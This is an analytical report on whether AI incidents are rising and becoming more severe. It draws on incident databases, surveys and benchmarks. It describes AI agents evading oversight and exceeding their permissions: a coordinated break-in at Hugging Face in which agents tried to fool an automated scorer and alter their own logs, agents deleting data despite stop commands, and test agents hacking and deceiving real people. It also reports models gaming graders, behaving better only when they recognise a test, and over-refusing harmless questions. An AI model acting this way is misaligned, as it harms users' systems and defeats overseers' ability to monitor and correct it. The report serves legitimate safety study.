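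Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also claimed that deliberately malevolent AI would do more harm, which fits what the database now shows better than their claim about failures does. The match is loose, since most deepfake tools are ordinary software that people use to cheat or humiliate others. Still, greater capability probably contributed to the increase in deepfake incidents, which Booth notes coincided with rapid improvements in the quality of deepfakes and in how easily people could make them. Better image generators help forgers do harm, whereas improvements to self-driving cars don't make passengers less safe.

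Some failures are becoming more common because more capable systems can do more. Atherton noticed an increase in early 2026 in cases where agents damaged the files or systems they were working on. One coding agent reportedly deleted the production database of the company PocketOS during a task that involved only a test environment. Another, asked to clear a project's temporary files, reportedly erased a user's entire drive. In late October 2026, agents that the firm Trajectory Labs was testing tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research organization.

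Chatbots that could only write text could not do any of this. The roundup for February to April includes seven incidents in its category for agents and similar tools. That is too few to show a trend, and calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the tasks that agents completed over the same period.

### What organizations report

Surveys avoid some of the bias of the press because they include organizations whose incidents never made the news. Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed business leaders in several regions, but not China, in 2024 and 2025. In both years, 8 percent said their organization had experienced at least one AI incident.

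Among the organizations with incidents, the numbers changed as follows:

| Incidents in the organization | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 42% | 29% |
| 3–5 | 30% | 50% |
| 6–9 | 13% | 13% |
| 10 or more | 11% | 8% |
| Unknown | 5% | 0% |

The survey provides little evidence that the total number of incidents rose, although Stanford HAI describes the results as an increase. Organizations became more likely to report several incidents rather than one or two, but the group reporting ten or more shrank, and those organizations contribute most to the total. If the top group averaged 12 incidents and each other group averaged the midpoint of its range, the average per affected organization rose from about 4.3 in 2024 to 4.4 in 2025. If the top group averaged 20, the overall average fell from about 5.2 to 5.0.

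It also conflicts with the growth in the databases, such as the 55 percent rise in the AI Incident Database's yearly total over the same period. One reason may be that many of the new incidents are scams and fake images that target the public, which a company would not count as its own. Managers may also not hear about every failure, or may prefer not to report one. Only one organization in twelve answered the question about numbers, so a few unusual replies could have shifted the percentages.

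The survey does not measure incidents per use. It counts organizations, so a bank that runs one chatbot and a bank that runs a thousand agents each count once. If the surveyed organizations used more AI in 2025 than in 2024, an unchanged 8 percent would suggest that incidents per use had fallen.

### Forecasts of the count

Projections of the incident totals depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. If the AI Incident Database's yearly count kept growing by 55 percent a year, as it did from 2024 to 2025, it would reach about 3,300 incidents in 2030, nine times as many as in 2025. At 50 percent, the yearly rate Booth gives for 2022 to 2024, it would reach about 2,750, and at 20 percent, about 900.

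Steady percentage growth is also a doubtful assumption. Use of AI can't keep multiplying once most people and companies have adopted it, and new laws or safeguards could reduce some kinds of harm. To reach 3,300 incidents a year, the database's editors would have to add nine a day, and in the autumn of 2026 they were adding about two. If the count levels off, it may be because the editors don't have time to add more.

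Abraham and colleagues made a forecast only for self-driving cars. In their data, the cars were in the phase of rapid growth in February 2025, mainly because companies were expanding their services. A statistical model based on past ups and downs predicted a return to a steadier level. They warn that the model's margins of error may be too narrow in volatile periods. Because the model is fitted to past waves, it also has little relevant data if companies start driving on a scale they have never attempted.

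The drug company Roche asked volunteer forecasters on the website Good Judgment Open how many health-related incidents and hazards the OECD's monitor would record. The monitor had 59 for February to May 2024 and 103 for the same months of 2025, an increase of 75 percent. For the 2026 period, the forecasters at one point put the chance of a total below 105 at only 7 percent, so they were fairly confident of another rise. The monitor uses software to find incidents in the news, so they could have expected a higher count because medical AI would become less reliable, because hospitals would buy more of it, or because reporters would pay it more attention.

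## Whether incidents are becoming more serious

Severity is how much harm one incident does. Most of the evidence on it is ratings that a language model assigned after reading news reports. A few recent incidents involving agents have much fuller records, which show both how much harm the agents did and how much they could have done.

### How the MIT tracker scores harm

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* now rates each incident separately for 13 types of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and loss of privacy. Each rating has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and "negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type. The first ten types came from CSET's definitions of harm. The tracker later added psychological harm, harm to people's understanding of what is true, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

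The MIT scale rates the harm that an incident caused, while an older scale in the AI Incident Database also counted harm that nearly happened. On the older scale, an incident was severe if, for example, it killed or gravely injured a few people, or almost did. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 could get one of the highest ratings on that scale because it might have led to a nuclear launch, but its physical harm would be negligible on the MIT scale.

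Each severity level covers a wide range of harm. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people but rate only 4 out of 5 for direct physical harm in the June 2026 data that *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses. The ratings are also rough, since the two human reviewers in the pilot study described earlier often disagreed about severity. MIT adds that language models can bunch their ratings in a narrow band instead of using the whole scale, which would hide the extreme cases.

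### Why averages mislead

Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 includes a name-reading system that skipped graduates at an Arizona college ceremony and a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI-enabled targeting system reportedly played a part. Each counts as one incident, so the total doesn't measure how serious the incidents were.

When a few events cause most of the harm, the average harm in a given year depends mainly on whether one of them happened that year. The figures below are invented.

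| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Loss in a typical incident | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Largest single loss | $10 million | $20,000 |
| Total loss | $10.99 million | $4 million |
| Average loss | $109,900 | $20,000 |

The number of incidents and the typical loss both doubled. The average loss fell by 82 percent because no incident in the second year cost $10 million, so looking only at the average would make AI seem to have become much safer.

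Averaging severity ratings has the opposite problem of giving the worst incident almost no weight. If 99 incidents rate 2 and one rates 5, the average is 2.03, whether the worst one cost $10 million or $10 billion.

A few years without a disaster are weak evidence that the risk is low. If a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, there is a 59 percent chance that five years will pass without one.

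Of the 1,498 incidents that Giudici and colleagues examined, 1,166 were rated 1 for direct financial harm and only 10 were rated 5. Those ten may account for most of the money lost, but the ratings aren't amounts of money, so they can't be used to confirm this.

Giudici and colleagues then compared ten types of harm using a version of the Gini index, a measure of inequality from economics, to show how unevenly incidents fall across the five severity levels. The index combines ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. Environmental harm scored highest, at 0.461, followed by damage to infrastructure. Toxic and malicious content scored lowest, at 0.359.

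Environmental harm scores high because AI incidents have caused hardly any of it. Under the study's formula, a type of harm would score 0.462 if every incident had a rating of 1, and environmental harm comes close to that. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports only one incident with a rating above negligible for direct environmental damage. Malicious content scores low because more of its incidents did real harm, which spreads their ratings over several levels.

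Giudici and colleagues suggest that the scores could help set priorities, but warn that a high score does not by itself mean greater severity. A regulator who used the scores without looking at the underlying ratings would start with the harms that AI has caused least. On another measure in the same study, which rises as ratings move up the scale, malicious content ranks highest for direct harm and environmental harm ranks lowest.

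### Trends in the ratings

According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the number of incidents with moderate or high ratings for several types of harm has risen every year since 2012, and it almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. At the rate Booth gives, the whole database was growing by about 50 percent a year at the time, so these incidents seem to have increased faster than the rest.

That is some evidence that incidents are becoming more serious. But more detailed news coverage could produce the same pattern, because the model can only rate harms that reports mention. A short article about a scam may mention only the lost money, while a longer one may also describe the victim's distress and stolen identity.

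Toxic and malicious content has also received fewer "negligible" ratings each year for seven years. This fits the spread of deepfakes, since a fake sexual video of a real person is likely to do more harm than a crude remark from a chatbot. For several types of serious harm, malicious users also cause a much larger share of incidents than before, so part of the rise in severity comes from misuse rather than failures.

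For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues tested severity separately from the number of incidents. They gave each of their 75 incidents a weight:

| Severity | Weight | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 |
| Minor | 3 | 39 |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 |
| Severe | 50 | 0 |

Ninety-six percent of the incidents were negligible or minor. The monthly count showed no trend. The sum of the weights rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). Abraham and colleagues see a possible shift toward incidents with greater impact.

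The ratings are too poor to support even that cautious conclusion. They come from a field about national security, in which the known fatal crashes do not count as severe. One of the three "substantial" incidents concerns claims that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and another, directions that the navigation app Waze gave during a wildfire. The fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the fatal Uber crash of 2018 each have a weight of 1 or 3.

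The weights total 180. Giving those two crashes a weight of 50 each would add at least 94 to that total. Both happened in the first half of the period, so the correction would lower the trend and might reverse it. The weighted figures are also not adjusted for the growth in mileage.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

TechRound, citing the news site Cybernews, reports that 37 incidents in 2025 involved violent or unsafe content. Cybernews considered this small group the most severe of the year. In some of these cases, chatbots gave dangerous advice about self-harm.

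Atherton's roundup lists 11 incidents linking chatbots to self-harm, violence or similar dangers. In one, OpenAI allegedly failed to intervene in ChatGPT conversations that preceded a Montreal web developer's suicide. In another, GPT-4o allegedly reinforced a California man's delusions before he attempted suicide. In others, attackers allegedly used ChatGPT to plan a mass shooting at a Florida university and a stabbing at a Finnish school.

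The accusation in the Montreal case is failing to prevent a death, while in the California case it is making a person's condition worse. In both, the dispute over causation is about what would have happened without the chatbot. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) ran into this problem when it applied a set of reporting criteria to ten incidents. It concluded that nobody can say, for a single conversation, whether the harm would have occurred without the AI.

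Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people who talk to a chatbot during a crisis would have died by suicide without it. The chatbot persuades 200 of them to get help, and they survive, but 100 other users die by suicide because of it. The total falls to 900 deaths, including the 100 that the chatbot caused. All 900 people had talked to the chatbot, and the transcripts may not show which deaths it caused.

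Comparing users with similar people who don't use chatbots would help settle the question. But people in distress may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, which would make chatbots look dangerous even if they had no effect.

Rating the harm is difficult too. Gomez and colleagues rated both psychological harm from chatbots and a wave of nonconsensual deepfakes made with Grok at 3 in several categories and at 4 in none, although regulators had treated both as severe. The scale had no way to combine several 3s. At the peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 of these images an hour, each of which might rate only 2 or 3 on its own. MIT's new category for psychological harm partly addresses this problem, but its tracker still rates each incident separately.

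For continuous harms like these, Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring the rate and raising an alarm when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. AI companies already have some of the data this requires. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude and found a severe potential for "disempowerment", such as distorting a user's beliefs or decisions, in fewer than one in 1,000 of them. The proportion rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

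This is a rate rather than a count, and it moved in the direction Yampolskiy predicted. But it measures the potential for harm, and people may have brought more personal problems to Claude in 2025, so the increase doesn't show that newer models treated the same users worse.

### What sets the upper limit on harm

The worst that a failure can do depends on what the system can reach, how fast it works, how many copies are running, and how soon somebody stops it. A rough formula is:

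**harm = copies × actions per copy per hour × hours until stopped × average harm per action**

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions an hour, and each does $1 of damage. If its user stops it after an hour, the damage is $100. A hundred such agents working ten times as fast for a full day would do $2.4 million of damage. But if they can access only a shared account containing $500, they can't lose more than $500. Permissions can therefore cap the harm regardless of how many agents are running, how fast they work, or how long they run before someone stops them.

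Narrow systems often had no means of acting outside their task, which limited the harm they could do. Agents can't do much useful work without access to things like email, files and money, so people give them that access. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite commands to stop. In May, a user reportedly got a trading bot linked to Grok to transfer $200,000 in digital tokens.

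An agent can also do harm through people who have more access than it does. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees not authorized to see it. Tighter limits on the agent's permissions may not prevent this if an employee with the necessary access follows its advice.

Trading software was already fast enough in 2010 to help bring down a market in 13 minutes, but it could only trade. Agents can work quickly on many kinds of task, including ones where people used to have hours or days to notice a mistake.

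When many copies of a system are running, one flaw can affect many people, even if the system is not an agent. In July 2026, the automated moderation system of Discord, a chat platform, reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. Copies of an agent may also share what they find. If 100 isolated agents each have a 1 percent chance of getting around a restriction, on average one will succeed. If that agent can share its solution with the others, all 100 may succeed.

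The last limit is whether someone can stop the system. A person has to notice the problem, decide to act and have a stop command that works. Yue's case suggests that the stop command may not work, and the largest agent incident of 2026 showed weaknesses in noticing the problem and deciding to act.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. OpenAI had assigned them cybersecurity exercises and meant them to work separately, without internet access. To measure the models' full abilities, it had left out many of the safeguards that its public products have.

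OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 of them found one another on an unauthorized message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*, they carried out around 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or about five a minute.

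The attack peaked between July 11 and July 13, and Hugging Face detected and stopped it. OpenAI did not discover until July 20 that its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer.

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also gained access to 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had used accounts on four other services. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. The company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials.

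Nobody was injured, and both companies recovered, so the incident would probably rate modestly on a scale of realized harm. Gomez and colleagues describe a similar gap in the case of a platform for AI agents that had left its database exposed. They rated the actual harm at 2 or 3 but thought it could have reached 4 or 5 if somebody had exploited the weakness.

Errors in the first account of an incident can also affect how serious it looks. OpenAI initially said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later examined the records at OpenAI's request. They found that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automated scorer. Some agents also worked on altering the records of their own actions. An incident database that relied on the first account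 would describe a simpler kind of cheating.

### A warning, or a failure that people caught

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of three outside investigators, regards the incident as a major warning and possibly the last clear one. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of cheating involved one agent editing a test or finding an answer file. In July, hundreds of agents cooperated for days on plans that none could have finished alone. Cotra considers the incident more than halfway from those earlier cases to an AI takeover.

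In August 2026, Cotra expected that within about six months agents would be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such an operation might then influence how later models are developed, and the failure could become irreversible. The agents in July had mostly tried to fool an automated scorer, and Cotra thinks later ones could be much harder to catch if they tried to deceive human investigators.

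"Halfway" is a judgment, since no agreed scale runs from cheating on a test to taking over a company. Her comparison with earlier cases also depends on which ones became public. By May 2026, before the July break-in, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and fabricated results. After the break-in, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. None of these reports includes a count of the tests that went as planned, so they can't show whether the failure rate rose.

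Other details of the incident are more reassuring. Hugging Face's defenses caught the intruders within days, and its own AI tools reconstructed the attack in hours. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in later tests, the setup used for ChatGPT reduced a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Some agents that came across the message board declined to take part. This evidence suggests that missing safeguards were a large part of the failure, and that it might not have happened with a public product.

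OpenAI's estimate for its monitor is probably optimistic, because the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, and the next incident may look different. OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot".

The repairs are less reassuring because they didn't keep the agents off the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, the company's security staff fixed several weaknesses and rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the board. By July 8, the agents had created a new one and were back on the internet. The staff had fixed the faults they knew about without recognizing that the agents kept exploiting them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become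 more capable.

People also depend on AI to investigate AI at this scale. The transcripts that METR and Redwood examined were about as long as 10,000 novels, and the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that they used $400,000 worth of AI processing to get through the material. The AI analysts sometimes made excuses for the agents. One suggested that a colleague had overstated its concern about an attacker's conduct, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which meant the agents' message board.

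OpenAI has since tried to stop dangerous tests sooner. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the July rate, the agents would take about 150 actions in that time, compared with 17,600 in the actual attack. The rule depends on staff recognizing how serious an alert is. On June 27, a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity by the agents, but the staff on duty decided to let the test continue.

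## Tests of whether more capable models fail less

In an experiment, researchers can give an older model and a newer one the same tasks and count the failures. Incident databases don't allow this comparison because people give newer models different work. Even driverless-car crash rates come from cars that drove on different roads.

The experiments below concern two kinds of failure. A mistake is a wrong result on a task the model was otherwise doing as asked, such as miscounting objects in a picture. An unwanted goal is a tendency to work toward something developers did not intend, such as a high score won by cheating. On a fixed set of tasks, more capable models should make fewer mistakes almost by definition, since developers measure capability largely by counting correct answers. This reasoning doesn't apply to goals, because a more capable model can pursue an unwanted goal more effectively.

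### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that test the same skill with different surface details. An original qualified only if at least three out of four people solved it without tools.

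The researchers asked each model every question six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model is right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries at a family of questions, with four tries per question. The top five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. On average, they would have been right on all 16 tries in 86 percent of families.

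The table shows seven of the 18 models. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the chance that a model will get a question wrong three more times after getting it wrong once.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries | Wrong three more times after one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 63% |
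| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 71% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 44.7% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 52% |

In 2024, researchers had found that larger models were becoming less reliable in some respects. On these questions, newer versions of the same model were more reliable than older ones, and each company's larger models usually beat its smaller ones. But Google's mid-sized Gemini 4 Neon did better than its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, and Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, largely because Opus refused to answer some harmless questions.

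The scores understate how reliable the models are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a panel of earlier models had failed. None of the 18 models was on that panel, so the scores are better for comparing them than for judging how reliable each one is. An older model that shares the panel's weaknesses may still look worse than it would on questions chosen another way.

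### Errors that repeat

If a model's errors were random, asking again would often fix them. Several copies could also vote on the answer, since they would rarely make the same error. Neither method helps if the model gets the same question wrong every time.

Most errors in this experiment were the repeating kind. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was wrong on 31 percent of tries. If its errors had been random, three more wrong answers would have followed the first only 3 percent of the time, but they did so 52 percent of the time. Repetition also explains why the top models did so well on the 16-try measure. If errors were random, a model that is right 97 percent of the time would pass all 16 tries only 61 percent of the time.

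For 16 of the 18 models, between 56 and 71 percent of errors were repeatable, with no clear trend from weak to strong. The exceptions were the weakest model, whose errors were the least repeatable, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, whose errors were almost all repeatable. These two results might suggest that errors become more systematic as models improve, but GPT-6.2 Astra made so few errors that its figure depends on about a dozen questions.

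Different companies' models also failed on the same questions. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, and 78 of the 108 tries at it failed. The other three questions had only 11 failed tries in total. A company that used one model to check another's answers would have missed many of these errors.

About three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Letting a model reason longer before answering helped far more with calculation than with vision. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's 16-try score from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67 to 70 percent on visual ones.

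Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. A person who checks only the answers to questions that look difficult will therefore miss the models' errors on tasks that look easy.

In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a riddle after the researchers had altered the key condition. This resembles the stand-in problem in narrow systems, since the model had learned something that usually leads to the right answer.

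### Guessing instead of declining

Stanford HAI reports results from AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law and health. The scoring rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones, but does not penalize a model for declining to answer. The "hallucination rate" ranged from 22 to 94 percent across 26 models.

The rates did not vary consistently with how capable the models were. Among Anthropic's models, the rate was 26 percent for the small Claude 4.5 Haiku, 46 percent for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6, and 61 percent for the large Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and its smaller version had about the same rate, at 89 and 90 percent.

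Stanford HAI does not say which questions this rate is a percentage of. It is probably a percentage of the questions that a model did not answer correctly. Opus 4.6 had one of the three strongest overall profiles on the benchmark, which would be odd if it had invented answers to 61 percent of all the questions.

A model that knows more can have a higher hallucination rate if the rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, gives 28 false answers and declines the other 42. A stronger model answers 70 correctly, gives 18 false answers and declines 12. The stronger model gives ten fewer false answers, but its hallucination rate is 60 percent (18 of 30), compared with 40 percent (28 of 70) for the weaker model. People who ask both models the same questions will get fewer false answers from the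 stronger one, but they may get more if they start asking it only questions at the edge of its knowledge.

Another benchmark measures how often models add false information when they summarize news articles. The top 15 models had rates of 1.8 to 5.4 percent, compared with 1.3 to 2.9 percent for the top models a year earlier. Stanford HAI points out that the two lists contain different models, so the figures don't show that any company's models got worse.

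A third benchmark, KaBLE, tests whether models can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. Accuracy on false beliefs attributed to other people was 79 percent for older models and 95 percent for newer ones, but on false beliefs that the user expressed in the first person it was only 52.5 and 62.6 percent. The newer models date from about May 2024 onward, so the scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but they show that greater capability can improve two closely related skills by very different amounts.

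### The arithmetic of long tasks

An agent has to get many steps right in a row. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent, and any error ruins the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is:

**chance of success = pⁿ**

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

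If an agent's success rate per step rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, its success rate on 100-step tasks rises from 37 to 90 percent. If users then give it tasks ten times as long, its success rate falls back to 37 percent, even though it makes a tenth as many errors per step. Each failed task may also waste ten times as much work.

The formula underestimates an agent's success rate if the agent can recover from its errors. An agent that makes an error in 1 percent of steps, but catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, has an effective success rate of 99.9 percent per step. Agents could probably gain a lot from such recovery, because the logs of Wang and colleagues' failed runs often contained evidence of the error before the task failed. Repeated errors also violate the formula's assumption that errors are independent, so some tasks are almost certain to fail and others are more likely to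 succeed than the formula implies.

Accuracy and consistency can improve at different speeds. Suppose one agent completes the same 70 of 100 tasks every time and never completes the other 30. A second agent completes each of the 100 tasks 80 percent of the time. The second is more accurate, but it would complete only about 33 tasks five times in a row, while the first would complete 70. A business that needs the same job done every day may prefer the first agent.

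According to Kelly and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and others, 2026) found that agents' consistency from run to run and their robustness to small changes in a task had improved, but more slowly than their accuracy. Anyone who judges an agent by its average score will therefore tend to trust it too soon.

### Models that learn to please the grader

Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning. Software called a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model that follows the developers' intentions and one that pursues high scores behave differently only when the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

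In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created that conflict by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. The other copy's documents said the reverse. If both copies write code in the style their documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader's preference rather than the users'.

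The documents had to describe both parties' preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's might reasonably assume that users shared them. To check the method, the researchers trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version had learned to please.

They then applied it to OpenAI's o3, using snapshots from a single training run that focused on capability and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. When the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the model's preferences changed comparatively little during training.

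Another experiment used promises instead of coding style. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Snapshot of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards completing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

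The late snapshot broke its promise far more often than the early one when the documents said that the grader rewarded task completion, but less often when they said that it rewarded honesty. More training had made the model's honesty depend more on what it expected the grader to reward, which makes the model safer if the grader is good and more dangerous if the grader is flawed.

The percentages don't describe how o3 normally behaves. Before training on the documents, the early snapshot broke its promise much more often than either figure in its row. The documents probably lowered the rate by drawing attention to honesty. OpenAI's public models also receive safety training, which these snapshots lacked. Because the model's capability increased along with the amount of reinforcement learning, the experiment can't show which caused the change. A company could conceivably make a model more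 capable without encouraging it to please the grader.

Højmark and colleagues also applied their method to versions of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Models can also learn to cheat when that isn't the aim of training. In the experiments described in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, language models trained on four games with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

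### Why varied training might spread the habit

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research, a group that studies AI deception, published it in December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper's framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies how training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

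A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model gets 10,000 practice attempts on one kind of task. A trick that works only on that kind of task can earn a reward on all 10,000. If the developers spread the attempts evenly over 100 kinds of task, each specialized trick can earn a reward on only 100 attempts, while the general strategy of working out what the grader wants can still earn one on all 10,000. The general strategy may therefore spread even if it was rare at first. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post, similarly finds in a toy mathematical model that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over.

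This prediction matters for Yampolskiy's argument about general systems, because developers need varied training to make a system general. If it holds, the same training that reduces mistakes across many tasks would also encourage an unwanted goal. But doing what the developers intend is also a general strategy, and varied training could favor it just as much wherever the grader scores correctly. Developers would still have to find and fix the cases where the grader rewards something else.

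### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that some of its test agents had been attacking real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. The agents had been working on two cybersecurity exercises since July 25, according to the technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

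Agents took unauthorized action in ten of AISI's 122 attempts at the exercises, or about 8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to deceive people. The project's developer refused the code, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

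Unlike most reports of misbehaving agents, this one gives the number of attempts. But the 8 percent rate does not describe ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, much as OpenAI had removed safeguards before the Hugging Face break-in. AISI had also set up the exercises incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution. According to Cyber Daily, AISI thinks this pushed the models toward more extreme methods. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not realized that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

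The faulty setup does not explain all the harmful behavior. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that in some cases an agent went straight to a harmful method even though it had instructions for solving the task as intended.

AISI then replayed the scenario to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked, and published the results in October 2026 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Yet when the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often described the attack as harmful. A written ethics test would therefore have given a misleading impression of how the model would act.

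Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic may have trained them to behave better, or they may behave better only when they recognize a test.

Suppose an older and a newer model each attack in 10 percent of the runs they take to be real and in none of the runs they take to be tests. If the older model takes 20 percent of all runs to be tests and the newer one takes 80 percent, the older model will attack in 8 percent of all runs and the newer one in 2 percent. Yet they would be equally dangerous in a situation that both took to be real.

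The test could also make a model look worse than it would be in real use, because a model that takes its target to be fictional may attack more freely, expecting to hurt nobody. AISI could not establish how far Mythos 5 believed the scenario was fictional. Telling the model in the replays that the target was real made no difference, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the model may not have believed what it was told.

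It would help if researchers looked only at runs in which a model does not mention being tested, but a model can recognize a test without saying so. Højmark and colleagues cite an analysis of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, which found signs of awareness of grading in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including some where the model never mentioned grading. A model's statements about tests can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI found that by the end of capability training, some models reasoned about tests in such elaborate ways that researchers could not tell whether the models thought they were being tested.

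Researchers may be able to get around this problem by changing a model's beliefs through training, as Højmark and colleagues did. They could train one copy to believe that scenarios like AISI's are real and another to believe they are tests, then compare how often each attacks. If newer models attacked less in both cases, that would be much better evidence that their conduct had improved.

### From tests to real use

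In the experiments, newer and more capable models clearly made fewer simple mistakes on the same tasks. The results on guessing are mixed, because a stronger model may give fewer false answers in total but still tend to guess when it lacks the answer. There is no general evidence that greater capability reduces unwanted goals. In the o3 run, siding with the grader became more common as training went on, and newer Claude models may have done better in AISI's replays partly because they recognized the test.

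Anyone who thinks safety training works would expect newer models to behave better. But that improvement would come from what developers chose to train for, and it might not continue if they put less effort into safety or if models became better at satisfying flawed graders. AISI considers it much harder to test whether a model will misbehave than to test what it can do, since a capability test only has to show that the model can complete the task.

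Laboratory results should predict mistakes in real use best when the work stays the same. If a hospital replaces one model with another and keeps the same questions, a fair comparison on those questions should predict which model will make fewer mistakes. The prediction will be less reliable if doctors start using the new model for harder cases or stop checking its answers.

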